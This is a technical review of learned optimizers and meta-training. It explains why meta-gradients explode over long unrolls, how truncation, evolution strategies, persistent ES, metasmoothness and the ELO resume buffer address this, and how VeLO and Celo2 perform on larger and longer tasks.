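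Standard software can fail even with this objective, because backpropagation finds the derivative of log F by computing F′ and F separately and dividing. At η = 0.5 in the example, it would divide −10⁻⁵⁸ by 3 × 10⁻⁶¹, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds both to zero because its smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵. Wang and colleagues tested this on a 20-dimensional loss whose best step size was about 0.03, starting from 0.1 and using runs of 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps. A hand-derived formula, which cancels the common factor before dividing, converged to the best step size every time. Automatic differentiation in TensorFlow never converged to it when the outer loop used plain gradient descent. With RMSProp, which rescales gradients by their recent size, it converged for runs of 10 and 20 steps but not for 40 or 80. Some meta-gradients therefore explode because of how people score a run and do the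 arithmetic.

### Neural networks under hand-written rules

Unlike a bowl, other losses can have several valleys where a run can end. Metz and colleagues (2019) illustrated the effect with the loss w²(w − 3)(w − 4), which has a minimum at 0 and a deeper one near 3.6. They started runs at w = −1.2 and varied the momentum. Runs with low momentum settled at 0, those with somewhat more continued into the deeper valley, and those with still more swung between the valleys before settling in one. As the runs got longer, the final loss nearly jumped at the momentum values where the outcome switched. The slope of the final loss with respect to momentum is enormous at these near-jumps, and elsewhere it doesn't show that a better valley exists.

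In the same paper, Metz and colleagues used Adam to train a small neural network for 40 steps at each of 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, keeping all the random numbers the same. The runs began alike but produced drastically different networks, although the highest learning rate was only 1 percent above the lowest. These rates are about 150 times Adam's default, so the example doesn't show how training with Adam usually goes.

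Maclaurin and colleagues had already run into this problem in 2015. They trained a network with two hidden layers for 50 steps at different learning rates, then plotted the final loss and its slope against the learning rate. At high learning rates, the slope no longer showed the curve's overall trend. At lower rates, it was useful enough for them to tune 800 learning rates at once, one for each combination of 100 steps, four layers and two parameter types. To stay in the usable range, they started with small learning rates and stopped when the meta-gradient began to grow. Meta-gradients can therefore explode even when the learning rule itself is not learned, and learning the rule does not always make them explode.

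### The 2021 demonstration with a learned optimizer

Metz and colleagues (2019) had already shown that a learned optimizer's score becomes a rougher function of φ as unrolls get longer. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this again and measured how the variance of the meta-gradient grows with unroll length. The learned rule had the same design as in the 2019 paper, a small network that processes each parameter separately. It trained a two-layer network with 32 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, using the same batch of images at every step, so the run contained no randomness. The rule's score was the average log loss over the whole unroll.

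They moved φ along a straight line and computed the score at each point, for several unroll lengths. At short unrolls, the score changed smoothly. At longer ones, smooth stretches alternated with rough ones that looked like noise, even though the same φ always gives the same score.

They then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to φ and averaged the score over many noisy copies. The averaged curve was smooth. (The 2019 paper gives 0.01 as the variance of its noise, which would make that noise ten times as wide.) They also measured the variance of the meta-gradient across the noisy copies. It grew modestly with the unroll length at some points on the line but exponentially at others, including one only 0.008 from the centre.

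It may seem odd that the average is smooth while the gradients are wild. Metz and colleagues explain this with a gentle bowl covered in ripples:

l(x) = 0.1 sin(kx) + (x/10)² + 0.1

At x = 2, the bowl has a slope of 0.04. With k = 20, the ripples add anything from −2 to 2 to that slope. Averaging over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 flattens the ripples almost completely and leaves the slope of 0.04. But estimating that slope by averaging the slopes at random points takes about 20,000 points to bring the typical error down to 0.01. Ripples ten times as fine require 100 times as many points. In the unstable regions, the steepness grows exponentially with the unroll length, so the number of runs needed does too. Comparing the heights of the curve avoids this, since the ripples are never more than 0.1 high. Evolution strategies use this idea, and Huang and colleagues say the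 field has turned to estimators of this kind.

Metz and colleagues acknowledge that many randomly chosen directions gave flat, well-behaved scores. To highlight the instability in their plots, they picked a starting rule and a direction from ten candidates. The demonstration therefore shows that unstable regions exist, but not how common they are.

The Jacobian explanation is also partly an inference, because Metz and colleagues measured Jacobians in a simulated walking robot, not in the learned optimizer. With a randomly initialised controller, many eigenvalues were larger than 1 and the product of the Jacobians grew exponentially. When they multiplied the controller's parameters by 0.01, many eigenvalues were close to 1 and the product grew little or not at all. Their formula applies equally to a learned optimizer, and the variance of the learned optimizer's gradients did grow exponentially,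 as the formula predicts. But nobody checked which steps caused the growth in the learned-optimizer experiment.

### From the outer loop to the finished rule

Even if unstable regions are rare, a few bad meta-gradients can do lasting damage to the outer loop. Huang and colleagues point out that inner loops are more likely to diverge in their later steps, especially early in meta-training. The resulting large meta-gradients distort the running averages in the outer loop's optimizer, and the distortion can persist after the loss recovers.

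Training is often fastest near the edge of divergence, so meta-training can also push a rule towards instability. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues meta-trained a rule that learns from unlabelled data in *Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2018). Unless they capped the rule's steps, these grew rapidly until training became chaotic. In the 2019 experiments, the variance of the meta-gradient from evolution strategies stayed constant, while the variance of the backpropagated meta-gradient rose from about five orders of magnitude below that level to about twenty above it.

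Once meta-training is over and the rule is frozen, the meta-gradient is no longer needed, so its explosion is no longer a problem in itself. The Jacobians still matter because they also determine how a small disturbance to the model's parameters spreads through the rest of the run. The rough curves from 2021 suggest that some rules strongly amplify such disturbances. But Metz and colleagues plotted them around a newly initialised rule, before meta-training, and did not plot the same curves for Adam, so the experiment doesn't show whether a meta-trained rule is more sensitive than Adam.

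A small piece of evidence on seed spread comes from almost the same setting. Wang and colleagues meta-trained optimizers of the 2019 design to train small digit classifiers, then tested each finished optimizer in five independent runs of 4,000 steps on small datasets and 40,000 on the full one. They left error bars out of their plots because the five results were too close together for the bars to be readable. Digit recognition is an easy task, five runs are few, and similar accuracies can hide very different weights. Even so, although this design's meta-gradients explode in the 2021 experiment, each frozen optimizer gave almost the same accuracy in all five runs.

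## How the outer loop is steadied

An outer loop that simply differentiates through long training runs is likely to fail, because the meta-gradients explode. Researchers have tried differentiating through shorter stretches, estimating the gradient without differentiating, and changing the inner training so that its gradients stay usable. Every remedy has drawbacks, and the simplest, differentiating through shorter stretches, can send the outer loop in the wrong direction.

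### Short segments and the bias they cause

Truncation cuts a run into segments, differentiates through one segment at a time and treats the model at the start of each as fixed. In a segment of 50 steps, the longest product has only 49 Jacobians, so the gradient is less likely to explode. The outer loop can also correct φ after every segment instead of waiting for the run to finish. But the gradient omits each segment's effect on later ones, so it favors rules that lower the loss soon, even if they make later training worse.

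The bowl-shaped loss from earlier has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in the other. If training starts one unit from the minimum in each direction, the initial loss is 50.5. One step with a learning rate of 0.01 reduces the loss to 0.49, while one step with a rate of 0.0198 reduces it only to 48.5, so an outer loop that compared the rates after one step would choose 0.01. After 500 steps, however, the higher rate has reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷, roughly 200 times lower than the loss with the other rate.

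In 2019, Metz and colleagues measured this bias in an outer loop that learned only Adam's learning rate. The inner task was a small digit classifier, and the learning rate started at 0.001, close to the best value. Each experiment split 10,000 inner steps into segments of a different length. With short segments, the outer loop lowered the learning rate and made the loss worse. With segments of 1,000 or 10,000 steps, it raised the rate and the loss improved. Gradients from early in a run pushed the learning rate up strongly, while later ones pushed it down weakly. When the segments were very short, the sum of their gradients tended to point away from the true gradient.

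The bias appeared with all six versions of the outer optimizer that Metz and colleagues tried. They also point out that a truncated gradient may not be the gradient of any function. If it isn't, the outer loop is not minimising anything, so no objective can be used to predict where it will end up.

They trained their own learned optimizer on segments that lengthened gradually from 50 to 10,000 steps over 5,000 outer updates. Fixed segments of 10 or 100 steps produced poor rules, and results with fixed segments of 1,000 steps varied widely between seeds.

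### Averaging away the roughness

Long segments bring back the exploding gradients, so Metz and colleagues also changed the objective. Let F(φ) be the score of a rule, with lower scores better. Instead of F itself, their outer loop minimises the average of F over small random changes to φ. Evolution strategies estimate the gradient of this average from pairs of runs:

g = [F(φ + ε) − F(φ − ε)] · ε / (2σ²)

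Here ε is a random vector whose entries have standard deviation σ. The computer trains one model with the rule φ + ε and another with φ − ε. The outer loop then moves φ towards the rule that did better, by an amount that depends on how much better it did. This estimator is called antithetic because it uses each ε with both signs.

As in the rippled bowl example, averaging flattens fine detail and keeps the broad trend. It multiplies the amplitude of a ripple sin(kx) by e^(−k²σ²/2), which was about 10⁻⁸ in that example. Averaging also hides any rule that works well only at one exact φ, because nearby values of φ score badly. This can lose a good rule, but it steers the outer loop towards rules that tolerate small changes in φ.

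The price is noise, which grows with the number of parameters in the rule. Suppose F is close to a straight slope over the range of the random changes, with gradient a. One pair of runs then gives (a·ε)ε/σ². The average of this is a, but its expected squared error is

(d + 1) · |a|²

where d is the number of parameters. For a rule with 197 parameters, the typical error of one estimate is about 14 times the length of the gradient itself. Bringing it down to a tenth of that length takes 19,800 pairs of runs. In practice, outer loops use far fewer pairs and rely on many small steps to average out the errors. Li, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies*, list this growth with dimension among the method's limitations, and it is one reason to keep learned rules small.

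Backpropagation can also estimate the gradient of the averaged score, and it is more precise while the runs are well behaved. Metz and colleagues therefore computed both estimates and weighted each by the inverse of its variance:

g = (g₁/v₁ + g₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

If the variance v₁ of the backpropagation estimate explodes, that estimate's weight in the combined estimate falls to almost nothing. Each sample takes two forward and two backward passes through the unroll. In tests, the combined estimate was more stable than either estimate alone and produced better learning rules.

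Evolution strategies can still be unstable when a few runs go extremely badly. In *Learn2Hop*, Merchant, Metz and colleagues (2021) meta-trained optimizers to arrange atoms into low-energy structures. The energy of two atoms rises as the inverse twelfth power of the distance between them, so a rule that pushes them too close together gets an enormous loss. Limiting the size of the meta-gradient did not stop meta-training from diverging. With plain evolution strategies, the rule started with simple descent, learned to find much better structures after about 300 to 400 outer steps, and then lost that ability.

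Merchant and colleagues fixed this by capping both losses at F(φ), the loss of the unchanged rule. Only changes that lower the loss then affect φ, however bad the others are. The cap requires an extra run for each estimate, and the outer loop no longer follows the gradient of the averaged score. A genetic algorithm, which tried 80 random variants at a time and kept the best, also converged steadily.

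### Persistent evolution strategies

Evolution strategies need two complete runs for each estimate. Applying them to segments is cheaper, but the truncation bias returns, because each random change affects only the current segment. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, removed the bias with a running total of the changes. Their method works as follows:

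1. Start two copies of the model from the same parameters, and set a running total ξ to zero.
2. Draw a random change ε. Train one copy for K steps with the rule φ + ε and the other with φ − ε.
3. Add ε to ξ.
4. Multiply the difference between the two copies' losses in this segment by ξ/(2σ²). Average over many pairs and use the result to correct φ.
5. Leave both copies as they are and go back to step 2. When the run reaches its full length, go back to step 1.

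To see why the running total works, take a rule with one parameter and a run of two segments. Suppose that raising φ by 1 in the first segment adds 3 to the loss in the second, and raising it by 1 in the second segment takes 1 off. The true derivative of the second segment's loss is 3 − 1 = 2. Truncation considers only the second segment and gets −1, so it moves φ the wrong way. In the persistent method, the two copies' losses differ by 2(3ε₁ − ε₂), and the estimate is

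(3ε₁ − ε₂)(ε₁ + ε₂) / σ²

On average, ε₁² and ε₂² each equal σ² and ε₁ε₂ is zero. The estimate therefore averages 3 − 1 = 2, as it should.

The terms that average to zero still add noise, and the variance of this estimate is 24. If both segments use the same ε, the estimate becomes 2ε²/σ², which has the same average but a variance of only 8. Li and colleagues proved, under a simplifying assumption about the loss, that reusing one random change for the whole run gives lower variance than any other schedule for drawing them. Vicol, Kolter and Swersky (2023) independently developed a similar method in *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single*.

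In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the outer loop trained a 1,762-parameter rule to train a small classifier of clothing images for 1,000 steps. The original persistent method took five times as long as the version that reuses noise to reach the same loss, and evolution strategies on complete runs took nine times as long. Truncated evolution strategies did not reach that loss in the time allowed. Huang and colleagues still used the original persistent method in 2026.

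These methods are unbiased only if φ stays fixed during a run, but the outer loop changes it after every segment. By the twentieth segment, the model has been trained with nineteen slightly different rules. Small outer steps limit the resulting error but slow meta-training. Li and colleagues saw little effect from this error in their experiments.

### Making the inner run smoother

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues kept exact gradients and changed the inner training instead. Their paper, *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), first reduces storage with an algorithm that saves the model at a few points in the run and retrains from those points whenever it needs a state in between. For a run of 1,000 steps split ten ways at each level, the algorithm stores on the order of 30 states and goes through training four times. This made exact meta-gradients practical to compute for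 models with billions of parameters, but with standard training methods these gradients were often infinite and generally didn't help improve the settings.

They then looked for training methods whose results change smoothly with the settings. Let f(z) be the result of training with settings z, v a direction in which to change them, and h a small number. The slope of f along v is about

Δ(z) = [f(z + hv) − f(z)] / h

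and their measure of *metasmoothness* is how quickly that slope changes:

S = |Δ(z + hv) − Δ(z)| / h

A small S means that the slope at one setting is nearly the same a short distance away. Computing S takes three training runs, at z, z + hv and z + 2hv, but doesn't require meta-gradients.

A value such as S = 200 is hard to interpret, so Engstrom and colleagues mostly used a version that compares the three models' final parameters and runs from −1 to 1. A parameter scores +1 if it moved in the same direction from the first model to the second as from the second to the third, and −1 if it reversed. The overall score averages these, weighting each parameter by the distance between its first and third values. If one parameter goes from 0 to 1 to 3 and another from 0 to 2 to 1, the score is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Three unrelated networks would score about zero, because the second network's value lies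 between the other two only a third of the time, but those cases carry half the weight on average.

The experimenters trained ResNet-9, a small image network, to sort photographs into ten classes. The settings were the pixels of 1,000 training images, which they shifted slightly in a random direction. Standard training methods were not metasmooth. Widening the network made training more metasmooth, as did scaling down its final output and moving batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, to before each nonlinearity. Batch size also affected metasmoothness.

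The most accurate versions were not always metasmooth, but the smoothest ones came close to the best accuracy. The smoothness score also strongly predicted how much meta-gradients could change a model's loss. The score measures how training responds to a small disturbance, so these results suggest that ordinary design choices can make training under a hand-written rule less sensitive.

Engstrom and colleagues also used meta-gradients to find a learning-rate schedule for plain gradient descent. They started from a constant rate that was far from ideal, and after 50 outer steps the schedule matched the best of more than 1,000 from a grid search. The test set had only 1,000 images, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. Each outer step also takes several times as much computation as an ordinary training run, and the steps have to happen one after another, whereas a grid search can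 run on many machines at once. They advise against using the method to tune a handful of well-studied settings. They did not apply it to a learned optimizer.

In a follow-up, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) returned to segments to reduce compute. They used meta-gradients to learn how much weight each training example should get, and differentiated through a whole run or through a tenth or a twentieth of it, depending on the experiment. Shorter segments proportionally reduce the compute for each outer step, but segments of only a step or so gave significantly worse results. The researchers suspect that such short segments explain some earlier failures of the approach.

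### Reaching the late steps with ELO

With a good estimator, the outer loop still has to decide which parts of training to practise on. If a learned rule makes an error eₙ at step n, then by a later step m the model is off course by roughly

C₀,ₘ e₀ + C₁,ₘ e₁ + … + Cₘ₋₁,ₘ eₘ₋₁

where Cₙ,ₘ describes how an error at step n carries forward to step m, as the product of Jacobians does for small errors. Late steps are therefore the most likely to go wrong, yet few inner loops reach them.

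Huang and colleagues built ELO (Efficient Long-Horizon learning) to correct this. After each unroll, ELO saves the model from the step with the lowest loss in a *resume buffer*. The next unroll starts from the saved model with probability 0.8 and from a new one otherwise. The buffer also saves the running total of random changes, so the persistent method stays unbiased. Since each unroll can continue from the last, the outer loop gets much further into training. Raising the resume probability from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the latest step it reached from 5,153 to 91,221.

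When the buffer is used alone at a high probability, it exposes the rule to long runs before the rule can handle short ones, and errors accumulate. The meta-gradients became much larger and noisier, and in severe cases meta-training collapsed.

To prevent this, Huang and colleagues had a hand-written rule, the expert, guide the learned one. Both rules propose an update at every inner step, and the model moves to

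(1 − w) · (the expert's result) + w · (the learned rule's result)

where w rises steadily from 0 to 1 over meta-training. The score that the outer loop minimises changes in the same proportions, from a measure of how badly the learned rule imitates the expert to the ordinary task loss. The imitation measure gives a weight of 0.7 to the difference in direction between the two updates and 0.3 to the difference in size. At first, the expert does all the training, which keeps the model on a sound course while the learned rule is still poor. By the end, the learned rule works alone and nothing holds it close to the expert.

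The best expert depended on the design of the learned rule. Adam worked best for a small network that handles each parameter separately, while Muon, a hand-written rule that works on matrices, was best for the rule from *Celo2*, which also processes whole weight matrices. Expert guidance without the buffer stabilised meta-training and greatly improved the per-parameter rule. Adding the buffer helped further, especially late in training.

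ELO meta-trained both rules on four tiny image tasks. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over three seeds, of much larger networks that the rules trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Learning rule | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Per-parameter rule, standard meta-training | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Per-parameter rule, ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
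| *Celo2* rule, standard meta-training | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| *Celo2* rule, ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The change in meta-training raised accuracy by 43 points for the per-parameter rule on ViT-B/16, an image transformer. The same kind of rule can therefore nearly fail or beat AdamW, depending on how the outer loop found it.

On language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, the *Celo2* rule with ELO reached a lower loss than both AdamW and Muon. With 1.3 billion parameters and about 10 billion tokens of text, it still beat AdamW and the original *Celo2* rule, but Muon did best. The largest model is the fairest test, because Huang and colleagues used the 30-million-parameter model to choose the experts and the 124-million-parameter model to choose the resume probability, which may make the results on those two somewhat flattering. They acknowledge that their rules carry over to larger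 models less well than strong hand-written ones do.

The choice of resume probability also shows how hard it is to tune an outer loop with small experiments. A probability of 0.1 gave the lowest loss on a small image task, but higher values did better on the 124-million-parameter language model, so tuning on the image task alone would have given the wrong setting for the language model. Meta-training the *Celo2* rule also took 24 percent longer with ELO than without it, at 6 hours and 25 minutes on one GPU.

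### Repeating the outer loop

A steadier outer loop should find similarly good rules each time it runs, but few papers test this. In 2019, Metz and colleagues ran theirs from several random starting values of φ and found that the finished rules varied in quality despite the combined estimator. Their main comparison used the best rules, which on most of 100 new tasks beat a version of Adam with eight settings chosen from more than 2,000 combinations. A rule from a typical run would do less well.

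In a variant of the experiment with batch normalisation in the inner networks, they reported all five seeds. Four of the five rules beat Adam with a tuned learning rate, and none beat Adam with eight tuned settings. One failure in five on the first comparison is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 70 percent.

In 2021, Vicol and colleagues compared persistent with truncated evolution strategies on a rule of the 2019 design. The persistent version reached lower losses and gave more consistent results across starting values of φ. The segments were only four steps long, which is a severe test for truncation. Removing the truncation bias therefore seems to make the outcome better and more repeatable, although this is one comparison on one inner task.

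More recent work has run several seeds mainly to find a good rule. *Celo* (2025), the predecessor of *Celo2*, used the same kind of sweep as Metz and colleagues in 2022, with three seeds at each of five outer learning rates.

Huang and colleagues do not report repeating meta-training. Their ImageNet figures use three seeds, but these repeat only the inner loop, so they do not show whether a second run of ELO would find an equally good rule. Engstrom and colleagues tested their learning-rate schedule with five seeds, but that schedule came from a single run of the outer loop.

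Without repeats, it is hard to tell how much of ELO's advantage comes from the method and how much from a lucky seed. Ten repeats of ELO with the *Celo2* rule would take about 64 GPU-hours.

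## Learned optimizers on larger, longer and different tasks

Suppose a frozen rule trains a model well except in one direction, where it pushes the parameters slightly uphill, so that any displacement grows by 0.1 percent per step. Over 2,000 steps, the displacement grows about 7-fold. If it began at a millionth of the size of a typical weight, it would still have almost no effect on the loss, so an outer loop that scores rules on 2,000-step runs would get almost no signal to correct it. In a 50,000-step run, the same displacement would reach the size of a typical weight around step 13,800, and the run would probably collapse soon afterwards.

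A rule can therefore show no faults in runs of the same length as those in meta-training and still fail in longer ones. Larger models and unfamiliar tasks add to the problem because they can change the growth rate.

### Keeping slow growth in check

Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, analysed this kind of growth on a bowl-shaped loss whose minimum jumps about at random, which imitates the noise of random batches. Their rule multiplies the gradient by αI + P, where α is a hand-set step size and P is a matrix that the outer loop learns. If H is the matrix of curvatures, each step multiplies the distance from the centre of the bowl, apart from the noise, by

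A = I − (αI + P)H

Because A is the same at every step, the run is stable if every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below 1. Along a single direction with curvature h, the eigenvalue is 1 − (α + p)h. With h = 1, p = −0.001 and no hand-set step (α = 0), it is 1.001, as in the example above. A hand-set step of α = 0.01 lowers it to 0.991, so the displacement shrinks.

For a symmetric P, Harrison and colleagues proved that no eigenvalue of A exceeds 1 in size if

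−α ≤ smallest eigenvalue of P

largest eigenvalue of P ≤ 2/L − α

where L is the largest curvature. The hand-set step gives the learned part more room to err uphill but less room before it overshoots. It also helps the outer loop, since an unstable rule has exploding meta-gradients. In a test with two parameters, a well-chosen α led to a nearly optimal rule within 1,000 outer steps. Badly chosen values could need 100 times as many, or fail altogether.

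They then applied these ideas to the learned optimizer with 197 adjustable numbers. They added a hand-written step, built from Adam and momentum, and let the network change the size of this step but not its direction. They also divided the network's output by the recent size of the gradients, as Adam does, and used strong weight decay in the outer loop to keep the network's numbers small. The new rule, STAR, has only six more adjustable numbers than the old one.

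In one test, both rules were meta-trained on 2,000-step runs of a single small classifier of clothing images. The old rule was unstable on almost all of 16 other tasks. STAR, with a suitable amount of weight decay, successfully trained a transformer with 175 times as many parameters as the classifier, for five times as many steps. On the tasks used in meta-training, it stayed stable for almost 100 times the meta-training length. A third rule kept the hand-written step and its learned size but dropped the network's own output. It beat STAR on some tasks and lost to it on others, so much of the improvement may come from the part that people wrote.

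Slow growth also helps to explain why, as Harrison and colleagues report, the performance of learned optimizers often depends heavily on the random seed of meta-training. In their experiments, the seeds that did badly often diverged or oscillated at much higher losses than the rest. They attribute this to small instabilities that long runs amplify. Suppose two runs of the outer loop produce rules with growth factors of 0.9995 and 1.0005 per step in some direction. After 2,000 steps, a displacement has shrunk to 0.37 of its size under the first rule and grown 2.7-fold under the second, and both may be too small to see. After 50,000 steps, it has practically vanished under the first rule and grown 70-billion-fold under the second.

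Not every early rule had this problem. In 2019, Metz and colleagues meta-trained one of their learned optimizers on runs of 10,000 steps, then ran it for 100,000. Its training and test losses stayed steady, but it never fully minimised the training loss, so it was keeping the model's performance stable more than continuing to improve it.

### Meta-training on a very large range of tasks

Another way to deal with unfamiliar tasks is to meta-train on so many that few remain unfamiliar. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) did this in *VeLO*, using random combinations of networks, datasets and losses as tasks. Meta-training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. It used about 4,000 TPU-months, which Moudgil and colleagues estimate is roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

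In VeLO, a recurrent network processes each weight matrix as a whole and generates the weights of a tiny second network, which updates the individual parameters. The recurrent network also receives the training loss and the fraction of the run completed. The user has to specify the number of training steps in advance but sets nothing else.

VeLO trained models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. On more than 85 percent of the tasks, a single VeLO run beat the best of 1,000 runs of a close relative of Adam, each with different settings. VeLO also did well on some kinds of model not used in meta-training, such as networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes.

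An independent evaluation by Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, was less favourable. It compared VeLO with five hand-written rules at default settings on four larger benchmark tasks. After a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one task, and Adam reached the target training losses much faster. VeLO did better on validation data, where it had the best speed score by wall-clock time. Rezk and colleagues suspect that its slower progress on the training data protected it from overfitting. They also think the original tests favoured VeLO because those tests resembled its meta-training tasks.

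The number of steps given to VeLO needs tuning. Rezk and colleagues gave it either the full number of steps that would fit into the time limit or 75 percent of that number. VeLO reached the training target in time only with the smaller number on a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, and only with the larger number on a model of molecules.

However, on two of the four tasks, VeLO's training loss varied between repeats about as little as the steadiest hand-written rule's, or less. On the other two, its variation was in the middle of the range. There were only a few repeats, but they suggest that a frozen rule containing a complicated network can vary by an ordinary amount between random seeds.

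A VeLO run is harder to forecast from its early steps. The outer loop scored only the final loss, and Metz and colleagues warn that the loss may level off or even rise for part of a run. It then tends to drop sharply just before the end, so someone who stopped a run halfway could easily misjudge what its final loss would have been.

### Where VeLO broke down

VeLO fell behind well-tuned hand-written rules on models with more than about 500 million parameters. It matched Adam on image transformers of moderate size but started to lag at 300 million parameters and did notably worse at 650 million. Metz and colleagues also used it once on a language model with 8 billion parameters. The run was unstable, and VeLO did worse at every step than an untuned hand-written rule that used a quarter as much data per step. Few of the meta-training tasks used models with as many as 25 million parameters.

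A smaller language model, with 100 million parameters, failed in a way that resembles the 0.1 percent example. Many runs diverged because the signals inside the network kept growing until the computer's arithmetic lost precision. Shrinking the weights very slightly at each step (a weight decay of 10⁻⁶) stabilised training, but it also gave VeLO a setting that people had to tune.

VeLO also did poorly on very long runs. Metz and colleagues meta-trained it on runs of up to 20,000 steps and then refined it on runs of up to 200,000. On a model that predicts the properties of crystals, VeLO was far better than the tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps. With 200,000 steps or more, it produced a worse model than with fewer. It also did poorly when continuing a finished run. When it took over a model that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss immediately jumped, because every meta-training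 run had started from random weights.

Metz and colleagues had not meta-trained VeLO on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. When they used it to train a simulated four-legged robot, the robot learned to walk with one training method, though less well than with Adam, and only stood still with another. Moudgil and colleagues later tried VeLO on three Atari games, and its scores levelled off far below those of a tuned AdamW. Yet Metz and colleagues had successfully used VeLO to train a 200-million-parameter model to play 46 Atari games by imitating recorded play. The difficulty seems to lie in learning from rewards, where the data change as the player improves.

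Most of these failures occurred outside the range of meta-training, where a careful user could have expected trouble. Predicting where the trouble would begin would have been much harder. The graph model began to fail when runs were about as long as the longest in VeLO's meta-training, but the image transformers caused problems only when they were more than ten times the size of most models in its meta-training.

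### Leaving the step size to the user

*Celo* reduced meta-training to 24 GPU-hours by splitting it into two stages. The outer loop first learned an update rule, then froze it and trained a second network that sets the overall step size during a run. The evaluation used 17 tasks not used in meta-training, with three seeds each. A run's score was the final loss of the best tuned Adam run divided by that of the learned optimizer, so a score above 1 means that the learned optimizer reached a lower loss. The average score was 1.20 with two-stage training but 0.89 when the outer loop learned both parts at once.

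That average leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs, so it measures reliability poorly. A second measure, the average shortfall below 1, includes every failure. It was 0.01 for the two-stage version and 0.16 for the other, so the division made bad results rarer. But the test runs lasted 2,000 steps, no longer than those in meta-training. Moudgil and colleagues later reported that *Celo* fails on large tasks because it learns the step-size schedule as well as the rule.

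*Celo2*, published in February 2026, therefore leaves the step size to the user. Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours on the four tiny image tasks. The finished rule stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the meta-training tasks by the paper's count, and reached a lower loss than both AdamW and VeLO. The amount of text and the batch size imply that this run lasted about 12,400 steps, or six times the longest run in meta-training.

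The hardest test of run length was training an image transformer on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, 25 times the meta-training maximum of 2,000. The 0.1 percent example uses the same two run lengths, but this run showed no instability. *Celo2* matched VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps, and the size of the model's weights changed much as it did under AdamW. On the Atari games, *Celo2* did about as well as AdamW when both optimizers had tuned step sizes.

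Moudgil and colleagues tested which parts of their recipe mattered by training a language model with 30 million parameters. They used a simpler version of the rule, in which the network updates every parameter.

| Version of the rule | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 3.812 |
| Updates not rescaled to a standard size | 3.961 |
| Updates rescaled only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| Network also sets a magnitude for each parameter | 3.900 |
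| 4 hidden units per layer instead of 8 | 4.128 |
| 32 hidden units per layer | 3.869 |
| No task augmentation | 4.417 |

Task augmentation made the largest difference. It multiplies the practice model's parameters by a random factor and compensates for this at the start, so the model computes the same thing but responds differently to updates. This gives the outer loop many variations of the same four tasks. Rescaling the updates also helped, but only if meta-training included it. Removing the network's control over magnitude improved the result, but removing half its hidden units made it much worse. Each version has only one reported result, so some of the smaller differences could be due to the random seed used in meta-training.

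The step size still needs tuning. The best value fell by a factor of about 23 as the language models grew, from 0.000464 at 30 million parameters to 0.0002 at 124 million and 0.00002 at 1.3 billion. AdamW's best learning rate fell by a factor of about 100 over the same range. On the smallest model, *Celo2* trained stably over a wide range of step sizes, but the highest, 0.001, did worse than the next highest. In the Atari experiments, the highest step size made training unstable, while changing the random seed made little difference, though the experiments repeated only the inner loop with different seeds.

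*Celo2* can do badly when nobody tunes its step size. Choi and colleagues tested several learned optimizers on 12 small tasks without tuning them for each task. On average, VeLO did 4.5 percent better than default Adam, and *Celo2* did 6.0 percent worse. On their small image transformer, *Celo2* reached 15.9 percent accuracy, compared with 25.4 percent for Adam. They had set *Celo2*'s step size to a constant 0.001, about 22 times the best value in the ImageNet experiment, which may explain much of the gap. VeLO chooses its own step sizes and still does this well on small tasks.

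Thérien and colleagues introduced μLO in 2024 as another approach to the problem of size. It combines a learned optimizer with μP, a set of formulas that adjust a network's starting weights and step sizes to its width, so that what works for a narrow network also works for a wide one. In Choi and colleagues' tests, μLO was among the best on tasks with graph-structured data but worse than default Adam on the image transformer, and its average gain was only 0.4 percent. The models were all small, so the tests didn't measure the benefit μP should bring. Huang and colleagues suggest combining μP with ELO.

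### How much the network can still do

*Celo2* passes the network's output through two fixed calculations before using it. Let U be the network's proposed update for a weight matrix W. After the first calculation, *orthogonalisation*, has been applied to U, the second divides the result by its root-mean-square size (RMS), and the matrix changes by

W ← W − η · U / RMS(U) − η · α · W

Here η is the user's step size and α sets the weight decay. If the network's output becomes a thousand times larger, the division cancels the increase.

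This turns exponential growth into something much milder. Each learned update has a typical size of exactly η, so all the updates together cannot move the weights further than the sum of the step sizes. In the ImageNet run, η rose to 0.000046 during the first 2 percent of training and then declined to zero, so its average was about half the peak. Over 50,000 steps, the sum is

50,000 × 0.000046 / 2 ≈ 1.15

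A displacement might still grow by 0.1 percent per step while it is tiny, but it can't grow 10²¹-fold. The limit is loose, though, because a common way of choosing the starting weights in a layer with 768 inputs and outputs gives them a typical size of about 0.04, and the updates could in principle move them almost 30 times that far. The calculation rules out runaway growth, but not a rule that keeps changing the weights without learning anything.

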